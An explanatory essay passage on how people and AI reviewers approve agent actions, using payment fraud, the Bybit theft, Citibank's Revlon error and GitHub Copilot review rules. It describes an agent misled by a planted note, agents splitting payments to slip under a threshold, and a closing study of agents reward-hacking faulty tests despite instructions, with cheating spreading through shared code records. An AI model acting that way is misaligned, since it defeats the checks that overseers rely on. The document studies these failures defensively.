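Even a careful approver needs to see how a request relates to the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026) tested how much it matters what human approvers are shown. In one example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to put raw invoice rows in the file it asks to send.

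Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence, for example by stating that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to an auditor.

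| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimated that organising the information reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The organised display did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised display.

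The fuller displays took about twice as long to use as the short description. Participants found them more demanding and refused slightly more legitimate requests when using them. If refusal rates stayed the same but only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, replacing the short description with the organised display would lead people to refuse about 190 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped.

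The rates probably wouldn't stay the same. Every second request participants saw was unsafe, and they had nothing else to do, which may be why even those with the short description caught 45% of the dangers, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies also used different commands and people, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from how rare unsafe requests were. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Still, the study gives some evidence that the same person catches more when the display shows what the action will really do, as Kodathala and colleagues found with AI approvers.

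### Rules that only say "ask"

Users could avoid some of these decisions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

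One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participants. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | AI model decides what to ask | User's own rules |
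|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. Its difference from the group that approved everything by hand remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the AI group did not.

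The reason is that the rules seldom allowed or blocked an action without asking the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about most overreach, and they usually approved it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under user-written rules, participants had approved 133 one at a time, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

None of the tasks required access to private information, so the firmer rule, "never", would have blocked all overreach of that kind without stopping any useful action. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what the day's tasks would require. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which suggests that a company can't judge how well it is protected by asking managers whether they feel in charge.

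The middle group also shows a weakness in sending doubtful actions to people. The AI model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Refusing everything it sent on would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. A traveller who says yes to 12-dollar insurance has arguably authorised it, even if the original task didn't mention it. In the group that approved everything by hand, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would find helpful. An accounts manager has less freedom, because the money belongs to the company. Yan's participants also risked nothing real. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people with their own rules said yes more often. Yan later added participants to that group without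 random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

#### Learning rules from past approvals

Yan suggests that software could turn repeated decisions into narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow future messages to that person without asking. That would cut the number of prompts, but it assumes that the earlier approvals were deliberate.

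Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against assuming that repeated approval reflects a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely people looked at a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the possible consequences. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue. A manager who clicked through twenty payments to one supplier in a morning hasn't necessarily decided that the supplier needs no more checks.

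Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the manager refuses a transfer because the new account is false, the agent shouldn't propose a smaller transfer to the same account.

### Changing the approver's work

A system can hold the agent's changes and ask the user for one decision at the end, instead of interrupting before each step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that works this way. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but the real files don't change until the user accepts the result. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

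With YoloFS, agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without it, and users had to respond less often. In another 11 tasks, a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three the changes remained on hold, so the user could still reject them.

The accounts department could similarly hold all payments until four o'clock and show the manager the whole list. The manager would make one longer decision instead of forty short ones, and could see five payments to the same new account side by side. But a hurried manager can approve a list of forty payments as carelessly as a single one.

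#### Planting test cases

A company can also plant harmless fakes among the requests so that approvers see apparently dangerous ones more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms.

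Chen and Howe tested a steadier version as an alternative to the breast screening procedure in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each image and a third decides if they disagree. In the laboratory version, a single observer read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, observers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one hardly changed. The experiments had only 14 initial observers each, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

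The result may be more useful for payments than for cancer screening. Chen and Howe wanted people to get better at recognising tumours, but a company may only need its managers to refuse payments more readily, especially if a false alarm can be resolved with one phone call. The company could also use planted payments to measure how many frauds each manager misses, as Anthropic's study did with swapped commands. The executor would have to block every planted payment, even if the manager approved it.

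#### Making people feel responsible

Companies often try to improve attention by making someone accountable for each approval. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. That link came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

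The pilots also tended to remember seeing warning signs that had never appeared. A manager asked whether the supplier confirmed a new account may make the same kind of honest mistake, so the company should have the manager record the call and the number dialled before approving the payment.

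## When approvers share the same weak points

The manager's note of the call helps only if the telephone number was genuine. Suppose the false bank notice also announced a new number, and a clerk copied both the number and the account into the supplier register. The agent proposes a payment to the new account. The policy service finds the account in the register and refers the payment to the manager because the account is new. The manager calls the supplier's number listed in the same register, and a thief answers and confirms the change. The thief had to deceive only one clerk, even though everyone followed the procedure.

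Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks fail at once. It can happen even when the approvers are careful and don't collude.

### What approvers can share

| What the approvers share | How one fault can get a bad payment approved |
|---|---|
| AI model or training data | The agent and the AI reviewer both mistake a forged notice for a real one |
| Context | Both read the same misleading summary of the case |
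| Screen | Several managers approve through one page, which shows the wrong account |
| Source of facts | The register they all consult contains the thief's account |
| Login system | An intruder who can reset passwords signs in as every approver |
| Administrator | One person can change the rules, the approvers' logins and the executor |

Most of these weaknesses affect people as much as software, so a company can add a second manager without removing any of them.

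Suppose a shared fault gets a fraud past everyone with probability s, and otherwise two approvers err independently, with miss rates m1 and m2. The probability that both approve the fraud is

s + (1 − s)·m1·m2.

With the earlier miss rates of 10% and 20%, a shared fault in only 1% of cases raises the share of frauds approved from 2% to about 3%. Adding a third approver who misses 10% but is subject to the same fault lowers that share to 1.2%, and adding more approvers can't bring it below 1%. At that point, the company would gain more from removing the shared fault than from adding approvals.

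A shared fault can also stop every payment, for example when the login system breaks down and nobody can approve anything. This is a nuisance, but no money goes to a thief as long as the executor fails closed.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The wallet holding it released funds only after at least three people had signed, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

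Bybit's signers used Safe{Wallet}, an outside service for collecting such signatures. Safe said in a statement, quoted in The Hacker News's *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), that the attackers took over one Safe developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions to get around multi-factor authentication. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. They then altered Safe's web page so that it behaved normally except when Bybit was about to move money from this wallet. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

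The signatures in the Bybit hack were genuine, and the program that counted them worked as designed. *Bybit crypto hack*, from Ledger Insights, reports that Safe's preliminary investigation found that the attackers had compromised only the user interface. The theft required approval from three signers, and compromising one laptop at another company was enough to get it. More signers using the same page would have added very little protection.

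The signers had another source of information. People who keep signing keys on a separate device can often read the request on the device's own screen, which Safe's page doesn't control, but this gives little protection if they can't interpret what they see. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such screens would have shown. Some devices could display the altered request, but mostly as long strings of characters that a person could easily confuse with the usual ones. Others couldn't display it at all, so their users would have had to sign without reading it. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of the same unusual type in January.

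Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked each transaction against preset rules might have prevented the theft. Such a service could have refused any request that did more than transfer money, if it read the request itself instead of relying on Safe's page.

Inspecting the page afterwards would not have revealed the problem. A forensic investigation found that the malicious code had disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*).

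### Citibank's Revlon payment

Approvers can also fail together without being attacked. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that to do this in a program called Flexcube, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying its whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal Citibank account.

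According to the trial court's findings, Citibank staff had to fill in three fields in Flexcube, the bank's payment software, to divert the principal, but the person who prepared the payment filled in only one. The second person, who checked the entry, and the senior manager who gave the final approval also believed that one field was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and all three expected the interest to go out. Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million.

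Some lenders kept the money, and the trial court ruled that they could. Dickinson Law notes that the mistake would have cost Citibank $500 million if that ruling had stood, but an appeals court overturned it in 2022.

The bank had given the three steps to three people, as a maker-checker procedure requires. That would probably have caught a mistyped amount. But all three checked the same screen with the same misunderstanding of how the software worked, and a fourth person with the same training might well have approved the payment too. A simple rule comparing the total about to leave the bank with the intended $7.8 million would have stopped the payment, even if the rule's author didn't know about the three fields.

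### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Approvers with separate training or separate employers may still share weak points. Software engineers tried a similar kind of separation with N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978. Several teams write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the system compares the versions' answers. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Both designs resemble a rule that two approvers must consent, and both depend on the programs seldom making the same mistake.

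*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which the researchers had already corrected after problems in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a more heavily tested program.

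The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs with the same failure rates would have:

| Programs failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Eight programs failed at once on each of two cases. Comparing their answers would have exposed some of these failures, because programs that fail on the same case don't always give the same wrong answer.

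Despite the geographical separation, one program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Several students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result once a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working alone go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification for these faults.

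Differences in difficulty alone can make approvers miss the same frauds more often than their average miss rates suggest. Suppose one fraud in ten is well made, and each approver misses 55% of the well-made frauds and 5% of the others, for an average of 10%. Two approvers who decide independently will both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3% of all frauds, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their averages. In general, if both approvers have the same miss rate on each case, the joint rate exceeds the product of the averages by the variance of that miss rate across cases.

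The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they stressed that it didn't make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The question has become practical again because AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program.

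### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A company might run its AI reviewer on a different model from its agent, hoping the two will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how similar different models' errors are. They used data from Helm, a public leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

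Comparing the models' agreement with random choice can overstate what they have in common, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two unrelated students might both pick it. But agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on the larger leaderboard, between models with the same basic architecture, so the questions don't explain all of it. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

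More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that replaces two mediocre reviewers with two excellent ones will probably have fewer misses, but both reviewers may make a larger share of the remaining misses in common.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often that happened, so it can't be read as an estimate of how often two approvers would both let a fraud through. An approver's verdict is also simpler than a multiple-choice answer, and two approvers who both wrongly consent have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The figure is more relevant when models have to report a fact. If two models read a blurred invoice and return the same account number, their agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right than agreement between independent readers would be.

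Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were counted as correct. The overstatement was often especially large for models from the same company as the grader. This is a reason for caution about Claude Code, Codex and Chrome, where the agent and its reviewer normally come from one company.

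Shared judgments can also harm an honest supplier whose payment one reviewer has refused. In a simulation based on real résumés, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected, but the result suggests that asking another model to reconsider a refused payment may help less than it seems.

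### Reviews by a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested more directly whether changing the model improves a second review. The October 2026 study used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Song compared ten kinds of review over 900 sessions. In the main comparison, each reviewer saw only the finished work, in a new session:

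| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The gain of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, but it has two possible explanations. GPT-5.4 may miss different errors than Claude does, or it may simply have been the better reviewer, in which case it would have improved any pair it joined. In this comparison, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, while Claude's first review found 56.

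If using different models was what helped, the mixed pair should also have beaten two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song could compare the two approaches on 29 of the 30 pieces, which contained 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gain of 4.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 10.3. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better one. To do that, researchers would need several models of similar ability, each producing some of the work and reviewing all of it.

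Other results in the study suggest that being different isn't enough. The findings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but it found only 20% of the errors in an average session, compared with 27% for Claude.

Even the mixed pair was not fully independent. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, while independent reviewers with their detection rates would have missed about 54 in common. By the earlier formula, that is a correlation of about 0.31.

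The size of the main gain is also uncertain. Song's headline pair was among the best available combinations. Depending on the sessions chosen, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30% to 42.7%. A program scored the reviews partly by matching Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first set were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found.

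Using a different model helps catch some errors but not others. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers and had two models from different families, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, review them. When the models read only the text, Pixtral caught 36% of the contradictions between numbers and Qwen caught 1%. But under ordinary instructions, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Overall, they caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check the claims raised this to 22.2%, so a company should try better instructions before it pays for a second model.

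Zietsman argues that reviewers also need an outside statement of what is correct, because otherwise they can only compare the work with what they already believe. In the four-model experiment on faulty programs, one program swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Only Gemini noticed the swap, and it did so in every run. Claude confidently asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rules. Automatic tests based on the real rules caught every planted fault, although they had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the faults were.

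In the accounts department, another model that reads the same bank notice also has nothing outside the notice to check it against. A call to the supplier provides an outside check, but only if the phone number doesn't come from the notice.

### Tracing the dependencies

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers don't trust chance to make duplicate parts fail separately. They look for faults that the parts could share, then change the design to remove them. A company can do the same with its approvers:

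1. List every party whose consent the payment needs, along with the agent and the executor.
2. For each one, write down its source of facts, its screen, its AI model, the context it reads, its login system and its administrator.
3. Trace each item back to its origin by asking who can change it and where that person or program got it.
4. Mark everything that appears under more than one party.
5. Suppose that each marked item is false or under an attacker's control, and work out whether the payment stops or goes through.
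6. Remove the shared items that would let it through, then trace the new design again.

The third step matters most, because approvers that consult different records can still depend on a single document. Suppose the accounts department obtains this result for the 48,000-euro transfer:

| | Agent | Policy service | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the account | Bank notice | Supplier register | Telephone call |
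| Origin of that evidence | Bank notice | Bank notice, copied by a clerk | Telephone number from the notice, copied by the clerk |
| Screen | None | None | Page run by the policy service |
| AI model | Model A | Model A, as reviewer | None |
| Context | Invoice and correspondence | User's request and proposed payment | Payment card and notes from the call |
| Login system | Company login | Company login | Company login |
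| Administrator | Head of IT | Head of IT | Head of IT |

The executor isn't in the table, but the head of IT administers it too.

The bank notice is the most urgent problem. Let R mean that the register is wrong because of the notice, P that the policy service makes a mistake of its own, and M that the manager does. The company pays the thief if both approvers fail, which is (R or P) and (R or M). This simplifies to R or (P and M), so R alone is enough to cause the payment. In fault tree analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, R is called a minimal cut set with one member.

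The manager's screen is a less obvious shared weak point. Controlling both the agent and the policy service was not enough to send this payment as long as the manager's screen showed the true payment details. But if the policy service runs the approval page, an attacker who controls both can show the manager the supplier's real account while collecting a signature for a payment to the thief. The Bybit signers were in much the same position.

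Working alone, the head of IT could add an account to the register, reset the manager's login and approve a payment in the manager's name. An intruder who took over the head of IT's login could do the same.

The shared AI model is a less serious weakness for this payment, because the manager must still consent. It matters more for payments below 10,000 euros, where the AI reviewer may be the only party that compares the payment with the user's request.

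#### Removing what they share

The easiest fix is to keep suppliers' phone numbers in a separate list that the clerk who enters bank accounts can't edit, and to ignore any new number that arrives with a change of account. Then, even if a false notice misleads the agent and the clerk, the manager will still call a number that didn't come from the notice.

The company could have the manager approve on a device that reads the payment directly from the executor and shows the full account number in a readable form. To limit the head of IT's power, it could put one administrator in charge of the supplier register and another in charge of the approvers' logins, and require both to agree before anyone replaces the manager's signing key.

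The company can also change the reviewer's model, but giving the reviewer a separate record to check may do more good. In Zanolini's tests, the rule that required consent from monitors that checked different records wrongly refused far fewer payments than the vote-counting rules. But the records must come from different sources. A vendor list and a payment history are not independent if the same notice can change both.

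Fixing one shared weak point can introduce another, so what each approver depends on needs to be traced again after every fix. For example, if both administrators recover forgotten passwords through the same help desk, a caller who deceives one employee there may gain both administrators' powers.

#### What tracing can miss

Tracing would probably have found Safe's web page in the Bybit case, but it might not have found the misunderstanding at Citibank, because nobody lists a false belief among the things they depend on. For the same reason, it might miss a kind of fraud that two AI models both fail to recognise.

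The company can look for shared weak points by sending the same harmless planted frauds to all the approvers separately and recording which ones each approver misses. If two approvers both miss the same frauds far more often than their separate miss rates predict, the company should look at what those frauds have in common. The test should include new kinds of fraud as well as old ones, because the approvers may have learned from the same past examples.

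Such tests can reveal a large overlap, but they can't easily rule out a very small one. To be 95% confident that two approvers jointly miss fewer than one fraud in a thousand, a company would need to plant about 3,000 representative frauds with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA about safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

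## Collusion and agents that approve one another

Collusion is cooperation between parties who were meant to check each other. Planted frauds can expose two approvers who make the same mistakes, but they won't expose a manager who is colluding with a thief, because the manager can refuse every planted payment and approve only the one the thief described in advance.

Two other situations look much like it in the company's records, because the payment again has every consent it needs. Each of these could happen in the accounts department:

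- The manager learns from the real supplier that the new account is false, and approves the 48,000 euros anyway because the thief has promised a share.
- A payment agent reads in the shared payment log that another agent split a large invoice into five payments of 9,600 euros, and that the system accepted them all. It splits the next invoice in the same way.
- A clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice and then approves the payment herself, or has another agent approve it on her instructions.

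Only the manager made a deal, so an investigator could find a bribe or a secret message only in the manager's case. The payment agent followed an example without agreeing to anything, and the clerk had nobody to persuade.

### One person behind both consents

The usual defence against the clerk is role exclusion, a rule that whoever does one part of a task may not do another. A company can fix the exclusion in advance by keeping separate lists of who may propose payments and who may approve them, with no name on both. An auditor can check the lists before anyone pays anything. The company can instead apply the exclusion to each transaction, so that the clerk may approve payments in general but not one she took part in, though the system then needs a reliable history of every payment.

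Suppose an office has four accountants. If two may only propose payments and the other two may only approve them, payments stop when both approvers are away. If each accountant may do either job, but not both for the same payment, any two at work can handle a payment. But then any of the six possible pairs could collude to steal, compared with four under the fixed roles. Two colleagues could also approve each other's payments all year without breaking the rule, so somebody should check the log for that pattern.

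GitHub uses both methods for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent proposes changes through pull requests, which other people review before anyone merges them into the project. GitHub bars the agent from approving or merging any pull request, whoever wrote it. The exclusion for each transaction applies to the developer who asked Copilot for the change. If a project requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The developer can still approve changes that colleagues requested from Copilot. Without the exclusion, a developer could have Copilot write code and then approve it, and the record would show two names even though only one person had made the decision.

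A reviewer can ask Copilot for further changes to a pull request or add code to it directly. GitHub's documentation excludes the person who asked for the pull request as an approver, but doesn't mention a reviewer who goes on to direct much of the work. A strict rule would treat that reviewer as another author.

GitHub's automated workflows can also run on Copilot's code before it is merged. Because they may have access to secrets, by default someone with write access to the project must approve them first. The documentation doesn't exclude the developer who requested the code from giving this approval. Administrators can let the workflows run without approval.

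#### When the approver is also Copilot

GitHub has a separate AI reviewer, Copilot code review, which only leaves comments by default. Since September 2026, administrators can let its approval count towards the number of approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). New code cancels its approval, as it would a human's. A few days before this change, GitHub had extended full reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent.

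Neither announcement makes clear whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot wrote the change. Under GitHub's rules for the coding agent, a human must review and merge its pull requests, so to be safe, a project should require human approval for them whatever the new setting allows.

Whoever writes a change can also rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same change. According to GitHub, the reviewer reads the project's review instructions from the version of the code under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. This is like letting the agent in the accounts department attach its own version of the payment rules to each request. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and excluding the instruction files should mean that a person has to approve any change to them.

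#### Tracing an agent back to a person

Role exclusion works only if the system can identify who is behind each agent. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its changes and the developer who requested them as co-author, and links each change to a log of the agent's session. Since June, its automatic release notes have also named the developer alongside Copilot, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). GitHub presents this as a way to give credit, but an exclusion rule needs the same link between developer and agent.

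When agents delegate, it is easy to lose track of who started a task. Suppose the clerk asks a scheduling agent to clear the month's invoices, and the scheduling agent passes the 48,000-euro invoice to the payment agent. If the payment request lists only the scheduling agent as its source, the clerk's approval looks independent even though the clerk started the task. Each delegation must therefore include the name of the person who started the task.

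The system also needs to check who controls an agent that approves payments. Suppose a clerk uses an agent to propose a payment. The manager is on holiday and has let an assistant agent approve payments, but the clerk can edit that agent's instructions. For both the proposal and the approval, the system could list everyone who started the task, wrote or can edit the agent's instructions, or can use its credential. The clerk would be on both lists, so the executor should refuse the payment. L3M's ban on agents granting themselves authority wouldn't catch this, because neither agent does so.

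Sometimes an action can't be traced to a person. When a bot opens a pull request and the system requests a review automatically, GitHub finds no licensed account to attribute the review to, so it can bill the organisation instead. Role exclusion still requires a named person, such as the employee who set up the bot. Software also compares accounts rather than people, so an employee with two accounts can pass as two approvers unless the company links each account to a specific employee.

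### The price of an honest supervisor

No exclusion rule stops two people who agree to cheat. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which became a journal article in 1986, set out the standard economic model of this problem. The model has three levels: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal.

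In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrived. If nobody can make secret payments, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and reduce the worker's pay when the engineer reports more faults. But if secret payments are possible, the worker can offer the engineer part of the pay that a clean report would save. In this extreme case, the engineer can understate the faults at will, so the reports become worthless and the owner might as well not hire an engineer. The bribe can also be a favour, which Tirole expected to be more common than money.

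The 1986 version gives the supervisor hard evidence, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. Let S and A be what the supervisor and the agent each end up with, after counting the cost of their effort. The principal deters collusion if

S(report) + A(report) ≥ S(hide) + A(hide).

Rearranged, the condition requires the supervisor's reward for reporting the evidence to be at least as large as the agent's gain from hiding it. Otherwise the two can hide the evidence and split the agent's gain so that both are better off.

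In the invoice example, the thief would gain 48,000 euros from the manager's silence, so this condition would require the company to offer the manager 48,000 euros for proof that the account is false. That is impractical, and it would tempt the manager to arrange a false invoice with a friend and then expose it. A manager with a large reward for refusals could also threaten to make trouble for honest suppliers unless they paid.

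The company can lower the necessary reward by making a bribe less valuable and riskier. Suppose a bribe loses some of its value because the manager has to hide it, so that only a share k of what the thief gives up benefits the manager. Suppose also that a later audit exposes the deal with probability p and costs the manager L in lost salary and punishment. If the manager cares only about money and the thief's gain is G, the reward R must satisfy

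R + p·L ≥ k·G.

With k = 0.6 and G = 48,000 euros, a bribe could be worth at most 28,800 euros to the manager. If audits expose one deal in five, no reward is necessary as long as exposure would cost the manager at least 144,000 euros. If they expose one in twenty, that minimum rises to 576,000 euros. Many managers would refuse the bribe anyway, but a company can't easily tell which ones.

The manager could also take money in advance not to call suppliers. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found. A manager who never calls has no evidence to hide and can truthfully say that nothing looked wrong. Telephone records are therefore more useful against this arrangement than the manager's written reasons.

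An AI reviewer has no salary and no use for a bribe, so Tirole's model applies to it only by analogy. The closest equivalent is the training reward. If a developer trained an agent and its reviewer together and rewarded both for completed payments, each would gain when the reviewer approved a bad one. Tirole's condition suggests rewarding the reviewer at least as much for a justified refusal as the pair would gain from the completed payment. This extends a theory about people and would need testing on AI models.

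### What fraud examiners report

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) provides the latest figures on employees who steal with help. ACFE is a professional association of fraud examiners. It collected 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, and compared losses by the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
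| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

ACFE plausibly suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person, but the figures don't establish this. A large theft may need more people, and senior employees, who cause larger losses, may find it easier to recruit others. Investigators may also look harder for accomplices when more money is missing. The rows overlap widely, so the number of perpetrators is a poor predictor of the loss in any one case.

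The sample is also unusual, because ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated in a period of less than two years. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that a second approver prevented, so the table can't show how often separation of duties works or how often collusion defeats it. Still, collusion is common enough among known frauds that a company shouldn't assume two people will never cooperate to steal.

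### Cheating that spreads without a deal

AI agents can jointly undermine a check without agreeing to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the answer the test expected.

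Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of one another's earlier code. The system marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

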